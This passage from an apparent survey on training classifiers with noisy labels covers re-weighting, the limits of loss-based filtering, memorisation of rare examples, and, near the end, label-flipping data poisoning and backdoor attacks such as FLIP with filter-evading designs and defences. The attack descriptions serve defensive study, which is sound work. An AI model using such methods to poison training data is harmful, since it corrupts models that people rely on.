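| Data and noise | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on trusted images | Learning to Reweight | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 40% | 68.1 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 60% | 53.1 | 78.8 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
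| CIFAR-10, flip 40% | 70.8 | 74.1 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 60% | 30.9 | 38.2 | 48.2 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-100, flip 40% | 43.0 | 46.4 | 51.0 | 58.6 |

Re-weighting lowers accuracy when the labels are already correct. On CIFAR-10 without noise, ordinary training reached 95.6%, Meta-Weight-Net 94.5% and Learning to Reweight 92.4%. Under 40% flip noise, GLC did better than both re-weighting methods, with 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 62.2% on CIFAR-100. GLC estimates the transition matrix from the trusted images and uses it to correct the loss.

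### Importance weights from known error rates

With a known transition matrix, a formula gives the weights directly. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, derive it for two classes, + and −. Let $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ be the probabilities that a label of each class flips, with a sum below one, and let $\rho_{-y}$ be the flip rate of the class other than y. If the true label of input x is y with probability P(y|x), the observed label is y with probability

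$$\tilde P(y|x)=\rho_{-y}+(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,P(y|x)$$

The weight is the ratio of the true probability to the observed one:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{P(y|x)}{\tilde P(y|x)}=\frac{\tilde P(y|x)-\rho_{-y}}{(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\tilde P(y|x)}$$

Multiplying each observed label's loss by this ratio cancels $\tilde P$ and leaves P. The expected weighted loss on noisy data therefore equals the expected loss on clean data, for any classifier and any loss function.

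Suppose both flip rates are 20% and a photograph certainly shows a cat. It is labeled "cat" with probability 0.8, in which case its weight is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If it is labeled "dog", its weight is zero. For an ambiguous photograph whose true label is "cat" with probability 0.7, the observed label is "cat" with probability 0.62. Its weight is 0.7/0.62 = 1.13 if it is labeled "cat" and 0.3/0.38 = 0.79 if it is labeled "dog".

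Liu and Tao also bound the difference between the weighted training loss and the clean expected loss for all classifiers in a given class at once. The bound grows with the largest weight and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for classifiers of limited complexity. It can't be small for a class of networks that can memorise any labels, because such a network can have a weighted training loss near zero and still do badly on clean data.

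The formula also needs $\tilde P(y|x)$ and the flip rates, which are usually unknown. If a photograph certainly shows a cat, the probability that it is labelled "dog" equals the rate at which cats are mislabelled as dogs. Liu and Tao therefore estimate that rate from the lowest probability of the label "dog" across the training set, and estimate the other rate in the same way. The estimate fails if every input is ambiguous. It also fails if a network has memorised the labels and gives each one a probability near one, because the estimated flip rates are then near zero and every weight is near one. Liu and Tao found that a simple probabilistic classifier estimated $\tilde P$ poorly, and one of their alternatives, kernel density estimation, works best with few input dimensions and plenty of data.

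Errors in the estimated noise rates carry over into the weights. If the true rates are 20% but the estimates are 10%, an image that clearly shows a cat but is labelled "dog" gets a weight of 0.63 instead of zero. Wrong labels then carry 12.5% of the total weight on clear cat images, which is less than their 20% share of the labels but more than the zero they should carry.

For more than two classes, *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* (2021) uses the same ratio with a known T and an 18-layer network. If $g_i(x)$ is the estimated probability that the true class is i, the weight for label j is $g_j(x)/\sum_i T_{ij}g_i(x)$. Computing this weight requires an estimate of the true class, which training is supposed to produce. Both versions also assume the error rates depend only on the class, so they don't cover instance-dependent noise.

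### Where training ends when a network can fit every label

Weights matter most when a model can't fit every example. A straight line fitted to curved data must miss some points, and the weights determine which. Weights matter less for a network that can fit every label, because it doesn't have to trade errors on some examples for errors on others.

Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training networks for 1,000 epochs to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They used 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number.

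On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The first figure uses majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some random variation, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The weights also had little effect when 5% of the labels were wrong. But these weights depended only on the class, so the experiment didn't test a weighting that singles out wrong labels. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated parts of the study and found the same fading effect.

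Logistic regression shows how the weights lose their effect. Take a linear classifier with score $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1. The second label is wrong and has a weight of 0.01, while the first has a weight of 1. Starting from zero and taking very small steps, gradient descent on the loss $\log(1+e^{-\theta_k})$ of each point gives

$$\frac{d\theta_k}{dt}=\frac{w_k}{1+e^{\theta_k}}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \theta_k+e^{\theta_k}=1+w_k t$$

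where t is the number of steps times the step size. For large t, this is close to $\theta_k=\log t+\log w_k$. The weight contributes a constant, while log t keeps growing:

| t | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₂/θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 10⁴ | 9.21 | 4.57 | 0.50 |
| 10⁶ | 13.82 | 9.21 | 0.67 |
| 10¹² | 27.63 | 23.03 | 0.83 |

With equal weights, the ratio is 1 from the start, and in this example it approaches 1 for any positive weights. At t = 10⁴, the weighted classifier still correctly labels a new input at (−1, 2) as −1, but only narrowly. By t = 10⁶ it gets the input wrong, as it would have without weights.

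The same happens on any data that a linear classifier can separate. Let $m_i$ be an example's margin, the score multiplied by the label, and $w_i$ its weight. Late in training, the example's gradient is scaled by about $w_ie^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\log w_i)}$, so the weight shifts the margin by a fixed amount while the margin grows without limit. The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, and the parameters turn towards the direction that maximizes the smallest margin.

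Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for any fixed weights between 1/M and M. Their bound on the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks as 1/log t, and the weights affect only the constant factor. Halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

For networks of rectified linear units without bias terms, they show that as a penalty on large parameters shrinks to zero, the smallest margin also approaches the same best achievable value for any such weights. This result is weaker than the linear one, because two networks with the same smallest margin can still classify new inputs differently.

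Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, allow the weights to change during training, as most of the methods above do. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. Their first case is a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than examples and linearly independent inputs. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so training can only add combinations of the training inputs to the starting parameters. Only one such combination fits all the labels, so any weighting that brings the training loss to zero ends at the same parameters.

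They extend this result to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models in their parameters. If each example's weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small, networks trained with and without the weights end with nearly equal outputs on every test input, differing by at most a constant times width^(−1/4). For logistic loss, they prove that linear models converge to the maximum-margin direction, but explain that their argument fails for wide networks without regularisation because the parameters grow without limit.

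These theorems don't cover ordinary deep networks that learn their own features. But together with Byrd and Lipton's experiments, they give reason to doubt that a small positive weight will stop a network from eventually fitting a wrong label.

### When the weights still matter

A weight of exactly zero removes an example's influence on training. In the two-point example, setting the second weight to zero keeps θ₂ at zero throughout training. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing training images from one class changed the final predictions, whereas weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Learning to Reweight produces weights of exactly zero, but each lasts for only one step. Meta-Weight-Net's output function never reaches exactly zero.

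Early stopping also preserves the effect of positive weights, because that effect fades slowly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their influence, while practitioners usually fine-tune it for three or four. Shu and colleagues trained for only 40 to 60 epochs and penalised large parameters, so their gains are compatible with the limit theorems.

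For the weights to matter, regularisation has to be strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training set. Zhai and colleagues tested this on a linear model trained on six MNIST images. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the training loss reached zero and all the weightings gave the same parameters, but with a coefficient of 10, the loss stayed above zero and the parameters differed. They also prove for wide networks with squared loss that if the training loss falls below a small value δ, the regularised weighted network differs from the ordinary one by at most about a constant times √δ. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The effect of a weight therefore depends partly on the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton know of no principled way to set the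 two together.

The weights also still matter if the loss can't vanish, as when identical images carry different labels. Xu and colleagues prove that the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that a linear classifier can't separate. The weights can also matter if the loss vanishes slowly, as in a result Zhai and colleagues describe for linear classifiers whose loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. If the loss in the two-point example were 1/m for large margins, θ₂/θ₁ would settle at the cube root of 0.01, about 0.22, instead of 1.

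### Recent work on learned weights

A clean set adds another source of information, but that information can run out during training. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, a 2025 analysis of weights learned from a clean subset, finds three phases. In the first, the weights rise for examples that agree with the clean subset. In the second, the weights of noisy examples fall towards zero until the loss on the clean subset levels off. In the third, small disturbances can disrupt the filtering.

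The last phase follows from the trial-step formula. Once the network fits the trusted images, $\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$ is close to zero, and so is its product with every training gradient. Scaling the weights in each batch to add up to one then magnifies the small differences that remain. The same study proposes a rule that needs less compute and avoids the two-level problem, and it reports better results than strong re-weighting and selection methods on synthetic and real noise.

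The two-level problem is also ambiguous when many networks fit the weighted data equally well, because θ*(w) is then not a single set of parameters. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) studies this on 5,000 MNIST images with 40% to 80% of labels randomly corrupted, plus 500 clean validation images. Candidate networks with similar losses on the corrupted data can have different losses on the clean images, so the method picks the candidate with the lowest clean loss before updating the example weights.

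Other recent tests avoid much of this difficulty by using linear classifiers. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under the Uniform Polyak–Łojasiewicz Condition* (2025) learns weights for 2,000 MNIST images, half of them mislabelled, and adds a penalty on large parameters, so the weights do affect where training ends. *SGHA* (2026) corrupts up to 99% of 38,500 training labels, which leaves only about 385 correct, but keeps 15,750 validation labels clean. Such a test can compare algorithms for the two-level problem, but someone with that many clean labels would do better to train on them directly.

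## Label errors that the loss does not reveal

Most of the methods so far, whether they drop examples or re-weight them, treat a high loss as evidence of a wrong label. This evidence can be unreliable even in ordinary data, without any attacker. Annotators confuse similar classes and guess at ambiguous images, which produces wrong labels with a low loss. Correct labels on rare or unusual images can also have a high loss.

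### Confusions between similar classes

Suppose doctors label some melanomas as ordinary moles. The two look alike, so a network may give the wrong label a fairly high probability even after it has learned much about skin lesions. Li and Wang (2026) measured how much such errors weaken loss ranking in *Beyond Small-Loss*. The overlap figures of 53% to 61% given earlier come from that study.

They froze a large image network pretrained on other data and used the labels to train only a small classifier with one hidden layer. Their main data set, ISIC2019, has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic categories. They changed up to 40% of the labels, either at random or to a similar-looking diagnosis, and ran each of eight methods five times. They also tried two other pretrained networks and a set of 17,092 blood-cell images.

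| Noise on ISIC2019 | Mean loss, correct labels | Mean loss, wrong labels | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 1.36 | 2.23 | 53.2% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 1.58 | 2.12 | 60.7% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 1.23 | 1.62 | 61.0% |

The overlap is the area that the two loss distributions share when each has a total area of one. If an example is equally likely to have a right or a wrong label, the best rule based on its loss misclassifies it with a probability of half the overlap, or about 27% to 31%, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Wang therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that loss can't classify more than half of the examples.

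A filter also needs only the low end of the ranking to be clean. Li and Wang compared loss with their preferred signal, which accepts an example when the classifier's prediction matches its label. They let both signals select the same number of examples:

| Noise | Share of examples selected | Correct labels among those selected, by agreement | Correct labels among those selected, by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
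| Symmetric, 40% | 38.9% | 82.2% | 95.2% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 40.7% | 79.2% | 82.2% |

Loss did better in both cases, so the paper's claim that the small-loss criterion "fundamentally fails" here is too strong. The results for symmetric noise are also inconsistent. The loss filter kept 61.7% of the correct labels and under 5% of the wrong ones, which is possible only if the overlap is at most 43%. Either the two measurements used different losses or the overlap estimate is rough.

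Filtering by loss still works poorly in the asymmetric results. With 40% of labels wrong, a filter would normally keep 60% of the examples. At about that rate, only 68.4% of the labels selected by loss were correct, compared with 60% for a random selection. Filtering by loss therefore removes about 53% of the wrong labels, while random filtering removes 40%. The agreement signal's advantage is that it sets its own, stricter selection rate without an estimate of the noise.

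### Rare classes

ISIC2019 contains 12,875 ordinary moles but only 239 dermatofibromas, a benign growth. Before a network has learned to tell the classes apart, standard cross-entropy pushes it to give each class a probability equal to its frequency. A correctly labelled dermatofibroma then has a loss of −log(239/25,331) = 4.66, while one mislabelled as a mole has a loss of 0.68. A filter applied this early therefore drops the correctly labelled dermatofibroma and keeps the mislabelled one. The network then trains on few correct examples of the class, so their loss stays high.

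Li and Wang found a severe case of this with Co-teaching, the method in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other. Under 40% asymmetric noise it reached 68.1% accuracy, which looks respectable. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for the eight classes, was 35.1%. Recall is the percentage of a class's test images that the network classifies correctly:

| Class | Ordinary training | Agreement filter | Co-teaching |
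|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 67.4 | 58.2 | 82.5 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 48.6 | 52.9 | 83.9 |
| Melanoma | 44.2 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| Benign keratosis | 39.4 | 38.4 | 44.7 |
| Actinic keratosis | 54.9 | 50.2 | 13.2 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 52.6 | 55.5 | 0.0 |
| Dermatofibroma | 50.0 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Vascular lesion | 71.6 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | **53.6** | **56.7** | **35.1** |

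Squamous cell carcinoma is a cancer, and this network missed every case.

With the other two pretrained networks, Co-teaching's balanced accuracy was 32.3% and 31.5%. The collapse seems to occur only with both class imbalance and asymmetric noise. Under 40% symmetric noise on the same photographs, Co-teaching beat ordinary training by 50.5% to 45.4%. On the blood cells, where the largest class is only about five times the size of the smallest, it won by 94.1% to 82.3% under 40% asymmetric noise. Li and Wang trained with a loss that gives rare classes more weight, which may have contributed to the collapse. If Co-teaching ranked examples by that weighted loss, the weighting would have pushed rare classes further up the ranking. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weighting did not cause a collapse under symmetric noise.

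The best method also depended on the type of noise. Early-learning regularisation, which keeps a network's predictions close to its early ones instead of selecting examples, scored 55.6% against the agreement filter's 51.9% under 40% symmetric noise, but 53.3% against 56.7% under asymmetric noise.

Loss-based filtering can fail on rare classes even when every layer of the network learns from the noisy data, so frozen features are not the cause. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) found this in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, where they tested ten methods on seven medical data sets. One data set, DermaMNIST, has 10,015 skin images in seven classes. They replaced about 20% of its training labels with plausible wrong ones, chosen for each image using another network trained on clean labels. Co-teaching kept almost all correctly labelled examples of the largest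 class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Correct labels in those two classes had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the data set.

Over the last five epochs, Co-teaching averaged 73.1% accuracy and ordinary training averaged 80.0%. At 50% noise, Co-teaching had higher overall accuracy, 65.7% compared with 55.4%, but it was still less accurate than ordinary training in most classes other than the largest.

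To isolate the effect of imbalance, Ma and colleagues removed images from a nearly balanced tissue dataset until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. Before the removal, Co-teaching had beaten ordinary training in every class at 20% noise. Afterward, it still did better overall, with 87.6% against 82.5%, but did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes.

### Ambiguous images and human errors

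Human annotators make many of their mistakes on ambiguous images, such as a blurred photo of a cat that could be a dog. If the network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, both labels have a loss of 0.69, so the loss contains no information about which is right.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected new human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to study real errors where the true labels are known. Each CIFAR-10 image has three such labels (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, 2025). About 18% of the labels in one random set for CIFAR-10 are wrong. The "worst" set has a 40% error rate, much higher than a typical annotator's, because it uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three annotators made a mistake.

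We can also use the two rates to check roughly whether errors are spread evenly. If each of an image's three labels had an independent 18% chance of being wrong, about 1 − 0.82³ = 45% of images would have at least one wrong label. The actual share is 40%, so errors cluster on certain images or classes, though less strongly than one might expect.

The medical benchmark includes three data sets with real errors. In DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs, community health workers supplied the training labels and an expert consensus supplied the true ones. Kaggle DR+ also grades retinal disease, and CheXpert takes its chest X-ray labels automatically from radiology reports. Average accuracy over the last five epochs, in per cent, was:

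| Data set | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | 46.4 | 38.3 | 41.1 | 56.0 |
| Kaggle DR+ | 65.6 | 62.4 | 54.0 | 65.9 |
| CheXpert | 37.1 | 35.3 | 21.2 | 40.5 |

Both filters did worse than ordinary training on all three data sets. Symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels without selecting examples, did better, though in some cases only slightly. The data sets are imbalanced as well as ambiguous, so the comparison can't separate the effects of imbalance and ambiguity. On DRTiD, for example, Co-teaching roughly matched ordinary training on the first three of five severity grades but failed completely on the last two. Still, the results show that success on synthetic noise is weak evidence of success on real errors.

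### Correct but unusual examples

If a training set contains only one photograph of a hairless cat, the network can't learn from the other images that such an animal is a cat. It can fit the label only by memorising it, so a loss filter tends to drop the image.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains what this costs. In his model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as hairless cats or cats seen from above, and the learner doesn't know how common each one is. Some subpopulations appear exactly once among the n training examples. If one of them makes up a share α of all inputs, its chance of appearing exactly once is nα(1 − α)^(n−1). Averaging over the possible values of α gives the expected share of a subpopulation that has appeared once:

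$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Feldman proves that each one-off example the classifier gets wrong adds at least $\tau_1$ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner.

Suppose there are 100 subpopulations that each make up 1/n of all inputs, where n is the size of the training set, and 10,000 outliers that are each 100 times rarer. In a typical training set, about 37 of the subpopulations and 99 of the outliers appear exactly once. Memorising the 37 helps on future inputs, while memorising the 99 is almost useless. But each of the 136 is a single example unlike any other, so the learner can't tell the two groups apart and has to memorise all 136 to get the benefit of the 37.

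Failing to fit rare examples raises the error substantially when there are many rare subpopulations. Feldman considers 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and failing to fit them raises the error by about 7 percentage points. With ten balanced classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

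Memorising can still improve accuracy when some labels are wrong. If the given label of a one-off example is still the most likely to be true, the best prediction for that example is the given label. Not fitting it then increases the expected error by $\tau_1$ multiplied by κ, the margin by which that label's probability exceeds that of any other label. With two classes and a 20% chance of an error, κ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Memorising a mislabelled example from a common subpopulation can do harm, because the model could have learned the true label from the other examples. Filtering by loss is therefore safest on common kinds of input.

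Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They scored each training example by how much more often a network classified it correctly when it was in the training set than when it was not. They estimated these scores by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. On inspection, the high-scoring examples were a mixture of unusual images and outliers or mislabeled images.

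They also looked for memorised training images that each helped with a particular test image, and found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100. Removing the training images in those pairs lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 test images involved. Most of these test images depended on a single training image. Some pairs were near-duplicates, which CIFAR-100 contains by accident. But these mainly account for the strongest influences, and more than 80% of the influences were weaker.

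This is good evidence that some high-loss examples are worth keeping. The size of the benefit elsewhere is less clear. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, reports more support from language tasks but questions how far the theoretical settings extend to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features, which would make the benefit wider.

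### Partial remedies

**Separate thresholds for each class** stop a filter from deleting a whole class because its losses are high. Ma and colleagues added thresholds that depend on class size to DISC, a method that selects examples by the network's confidence and corrects some labels. They also added softened labels during warm-up and a more noise-tolerant loss. Final accuracy rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD, from 54.0% to 68.5% on Kaggle DR+ and from 31.4% to 40.7% on CheXpert. But on all three datasets, the modified method's accuracy at its best epoch was within two percentage points of ordinary training's at its best epoch. The three changes were made together, so the benefit of the thresholds alone is unknown.

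Thresholds also can't fix a rare class that contains many mislabelled examples from a common one. If annotators labelled 2% of the 12,875 moles as dermatofibromas, that class would contain about 258 mislabelled examples and at most 239 correct ones. A filter that assumed a 2% error rate within the class would keep nearly all of the wrong labels.

**Tracking an example over training** can expose a wrong label that the network has since memorised, as RSL does by averaging losses. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) averages the margin between the score of the given label y and the highest other score over T epochs:

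$$\text{AUM}(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_y^{(t)}(x)-\max_{j\ne y}z_j^{(t)}(x)\right)$$

When an image of a dog is labelled "cat", its margin is negative while the other dog images lead the network to predict "dog". These negative values keep its average margin low even after the network memorises the label.

To choose a cut-off, the method assigns a small part of the training data to a made-up extra class. The network can fit these labels only by memorising them, so their margins serve as a reference for memorised labels. In the version that Pellegrino and colleagues describe, the cut-off is the 99th percentile of those margins. This doesn't require knowing the corruption rate, but it detects labels that the rest of the data doesn't support, and some of those can be correct. If the network represents the hairless cat as more similar to a dog, the cat's margin could follow the same path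 as the mislabelled dog's.

Sun and colleagues use agreement with neighbours as a second check. It can keep a correctly labelled hard image from being discarded if the image belongs to a well-represented group, but the hairless cat has no similar images nearby to support its label. The check also becomes worse at catching wrong labels if it is applied too late in training. Feldman and Zhang trained a new final layer on the features of a network that had already learned from all the data. By their measure, only 38 examples needed memorising, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. They infer that the original network had already moved memorised examples close to others with the same label. A mislabelled example would then have neighbours that share its wrong label.

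**Losses that treat hard examples differently** mostly don't distinguish them from mislabelled ones. Pellegrino and colleagues test two losses that deliberately treat both kinds of example alike. Piecewise-zero loss ignores an example when the predicted probability p of its label falls below a cut-off. Blurry loss is $-p^\gamma\log p$, which falls as p approaches zero. With γ = 1, any example whose label has a probability below 0.37 pushes the network away from that label, even if the label is correct. Both losses are introduced after a period of ordinary training, and they beat earlier robust losses at finding label errors in nearly all of the tests. Accepting false alarms in order to find more errors is sensible if a person then reviews the flagged examples, since a false alarm takes only some of the reviewer's time.

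*LiLAW* (2025) learns separate weights for easy, moderate and hard examples. But the images it shows as the clearest "hard" cases are mislabelled, and the network increasingly predicts their true class. The "hard" category seems to capture examples where the network confidently predicts a class other than the label, rather than examples that are difficult to classify.

### Different errors, identical data

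Better scores can reduce these mistakes but can't eliminate them, because the same data can come from different patterns of error. If $P(i|x)$ is the probability that input x truly belongs to class i, and $T_{ij}(x)$ is the probability that an annotator labels it j in that case, the observed labels follow

$$\tilde P(j|x)=\sum_i P(i|x)\,T_{ij}(x)$$

The data reveal at most the left side. Many combinations of true probabilities and error rates on the right produce the same result.

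In a group of skin lesions that look alike in photographs, 70% might be labelled "mole" and 30% "melanoma". The labels could come from biopsies and all be correct, in which case 30% of lesions with this appearance really are melanomas. Or all the lesions could be moles, and doctors working from the photographs mislabelled 30% of them. The training data look the same in both cases, so any score computed from them, whether a loss, a margin or a neighbour count, has the same distribution. If a filter rejects a share q of the melanoma labels, it wrongly rejects a share q in the first case and wrongly keeps a share 1 − q in the second. These error rates add up to one, so any filter misjudges at least half of the melanoma labels in at least one of the two cases.

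More photographs would not help. The theorems that support loss ranking avoid the problem by assuming that every input has one true class and that error rates depend only on that class, which rules out the first case. Outside information can also resolve the ambiguity. Biopsies on a sample of the lesions would show whether melanomas occur in this group at all. If some of the melanoma labels were right and others wrong, the sample would give the error rate for the remaining lesions, but we still couldn't tell from the photographs which of the remaining labels to reject.

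## Labels chosen by an attacker

Annotators' mistakes sometimes get past a loss filter by accident. An attacker can choose wrong labels that get past it, because the filter scores examples using a model trained on the corrupted data. Wrong labels that agree with each other train that model toward the same wrong predictions, and if their effect is strong enough, they get a low loss and the filter keeps them.

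Suppose a training set of 50,000 images consists of 500 groups of 100 near-identical images, with one true class per group. Random errors at a rate of 1% put about one wrong label in each group. Early in training, the network gives that label a probability of about 0.01, so its loss is about 4.6 and a filter finds it easily. An attacker who may change the same number of labels can relabel 60 images in each of eight groups, giving all 60 the same wrong class. In those groups, the shared push described earlier stops when the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.6 and the true class 0.4. The wrong labels then have a loss of 0.51 and the right ones 0.92, so within these groups the filter removes the right labels first.

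### Coordinated examples against linear classifiers

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested whether coordinated examples could get past filters. They mainly used support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to separate two classes by a wide margin. The attacker could add examples amounting to 3% of the clean training set. The defender then removed the most unusual 5% of each class and trained on the rest. Koh and colleagues tried five ways of deciding what was unusual, one at a time:

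- the distance from the centre of the labelled class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres
- the loss under a model trained on all the data
- the part of the input that the data's main directions of variation can't account for
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

An attack counted as successful only if it substantially raised test error against all five defenses. In spam detection on the Enron emails, error rose from 3% to 24% after the attacker added about 124 messages to 4,137. On IMDB film reviews, it rose from 12% to 29%. The Enron increase is seven times the share of added data, far more than the error of about ε that no method can rule out.

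Clustering the poisoned examples helps an attacker get past the loss filter. If several are nearly alike, a model that fits one fits them all, which lowers the total loss more than fitting an isolated example would. Koh and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the filter, clustering doesn't weaken an attack on a support vector machine or logistic regression. None of the older attacks they tried got past the five defences, so stopping an attacker who ignores the filter is weak evidence that the filter is secure.

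The attacker in this experiment wrote new inputs as well as labels, and knew the test set, the clean training set and the training procedure. The inputs could be word counts that match no real sentence, and a human reader might notice such inputs. The models were linear, and the loss filter ranked examples only once, after full training. The results therefore don't show how well the attack would work against a filter that acts during a deep network's early epochs, or if the attacker could change only labels.

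### Deep networks and label changes alone

An attacker can do a lot of damage by changing only training labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) reports an attack on a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. The classifier was built by training only the last layer of a deep network on 1,800 images. For more than 99% of test images, changing at most 23 training labels was enough to change the prediction. The attacker chose a separate set of labels for each test image, so this doesn't mean that 23 changes would ruin the whole classifier.

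An attacker can also change labels to harm the model as a whole. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that carefully chosen changes to 5% of the labels can turn the average gradient away from the direction the unaltered labels would give, which lowers accuracy or makes training unstable.

The clearest evidence for deep networks trained from scratch comes from backdoors. A network with a backdoor works normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern over the image, and then predicts a class of the attacker's choice. Attackers usually put the trigger into some training images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that this isn't necessary. Their attack, FLIP, leaves every training image as it was and changes only labels. With a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it had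 these results, in per cent:

| Labels changed | Accuracy on ordinary images | Trucks with the trigger classified as deer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4 | 0.1 |
| 150 | 92.3 | 12.4 |
| 300 | 92.1 | 54.9 |
| 500 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| 1,000 | 90.7 | 99.4 |
| 1,500 | 89.9 | 99.8 |

The attack doesn't always work this well. With 1,000 changes, it succeeded 48% of the time against another type of network, VGG, and only 21% of the time when the trigger altered three pixels. But the attacker doesn't need to know which network the victim will use. With 1,500 changes, labels chosen for the 32-layer network worked 98% of the time on an 18-layer one. The choice of images matters, since random relabelling needed about ten times as many changes.

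Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested a loss filter against FLIP, with 1,500 labels changed. They compared it with a check that takes its features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, so the features don't depend on the suspect labels. The check flags an image if its features are closer to the average features of another class than to those of its own.

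| | Trucks to deer | Dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images removed to catch 90% of changed labels, by loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |
| Clean images removed to catch 90% of changed labels, by class averages | 69 | 2,082 |
| Attack success with no defence | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Attack success after removing about 3,000 images by class averages and retraining | 0.2% | 24.3% |

The loss filter would have to discard 31% of the training set in the first case and 61% in the second, including the changed labels. But Dey and Islam measured the losses after full training, when the network had already fitted many of the wrong labels. A filter that acts in the early epochs might do better.

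Their most informative experiment keeps the test fixed and changes only the features. The test counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours carry a different label. On dogs and cats, with features from the network trained on the poisoned labels, it ranked a changed label as more suspicious than an unchanged one only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The figure was 97% with DINOv2's features and 99.5% with features from the victim's own architecture trained on clean labels. Features learned from labels therefore work well for this test, unless the network learns them from the same labels that are being checked.

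Even with good features, an attacker can get some wrong labels past the check where classes overlap. In CIFAR-10, 265 dogs have cats as at least half of their 20 nearest neighbours, but no truck has that many deer. This probably explains why the check removed the truck-deer backdoor and only weakened the dog-cat one. After the check, the network still mistook 24% of the triggered dogs for cats. A network trained on clean labels does so for 6% of them, so roughly 18 percentage points are due to the attack.

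Detection scores can also be misleading. Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities, ranked changed dog labels above unchanged ones slightly better than the class averages did. But when both methods removed the same number of images, the attack's success rate was 67% with Confident Learning and 26% with the class averages. The defender deletes only the most suspicious images, so a score averaged over the whole ranking is a poor guide to which ones will be deleted.

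An attacker who knew about the class-average check could choose labels to avoid it, and the check then found only 1.4% of the changed labels on dogs and cats. However, avoiding detection also weakened the attack. In a related test with attackers who avoided one check or the other, the backdoor worked only 14% to 24% of the time after filtering, and filtering accounted for only four or five percentage points of the reduction. Dey and Islam treat this as a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

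### Backdoored images with high or low loss

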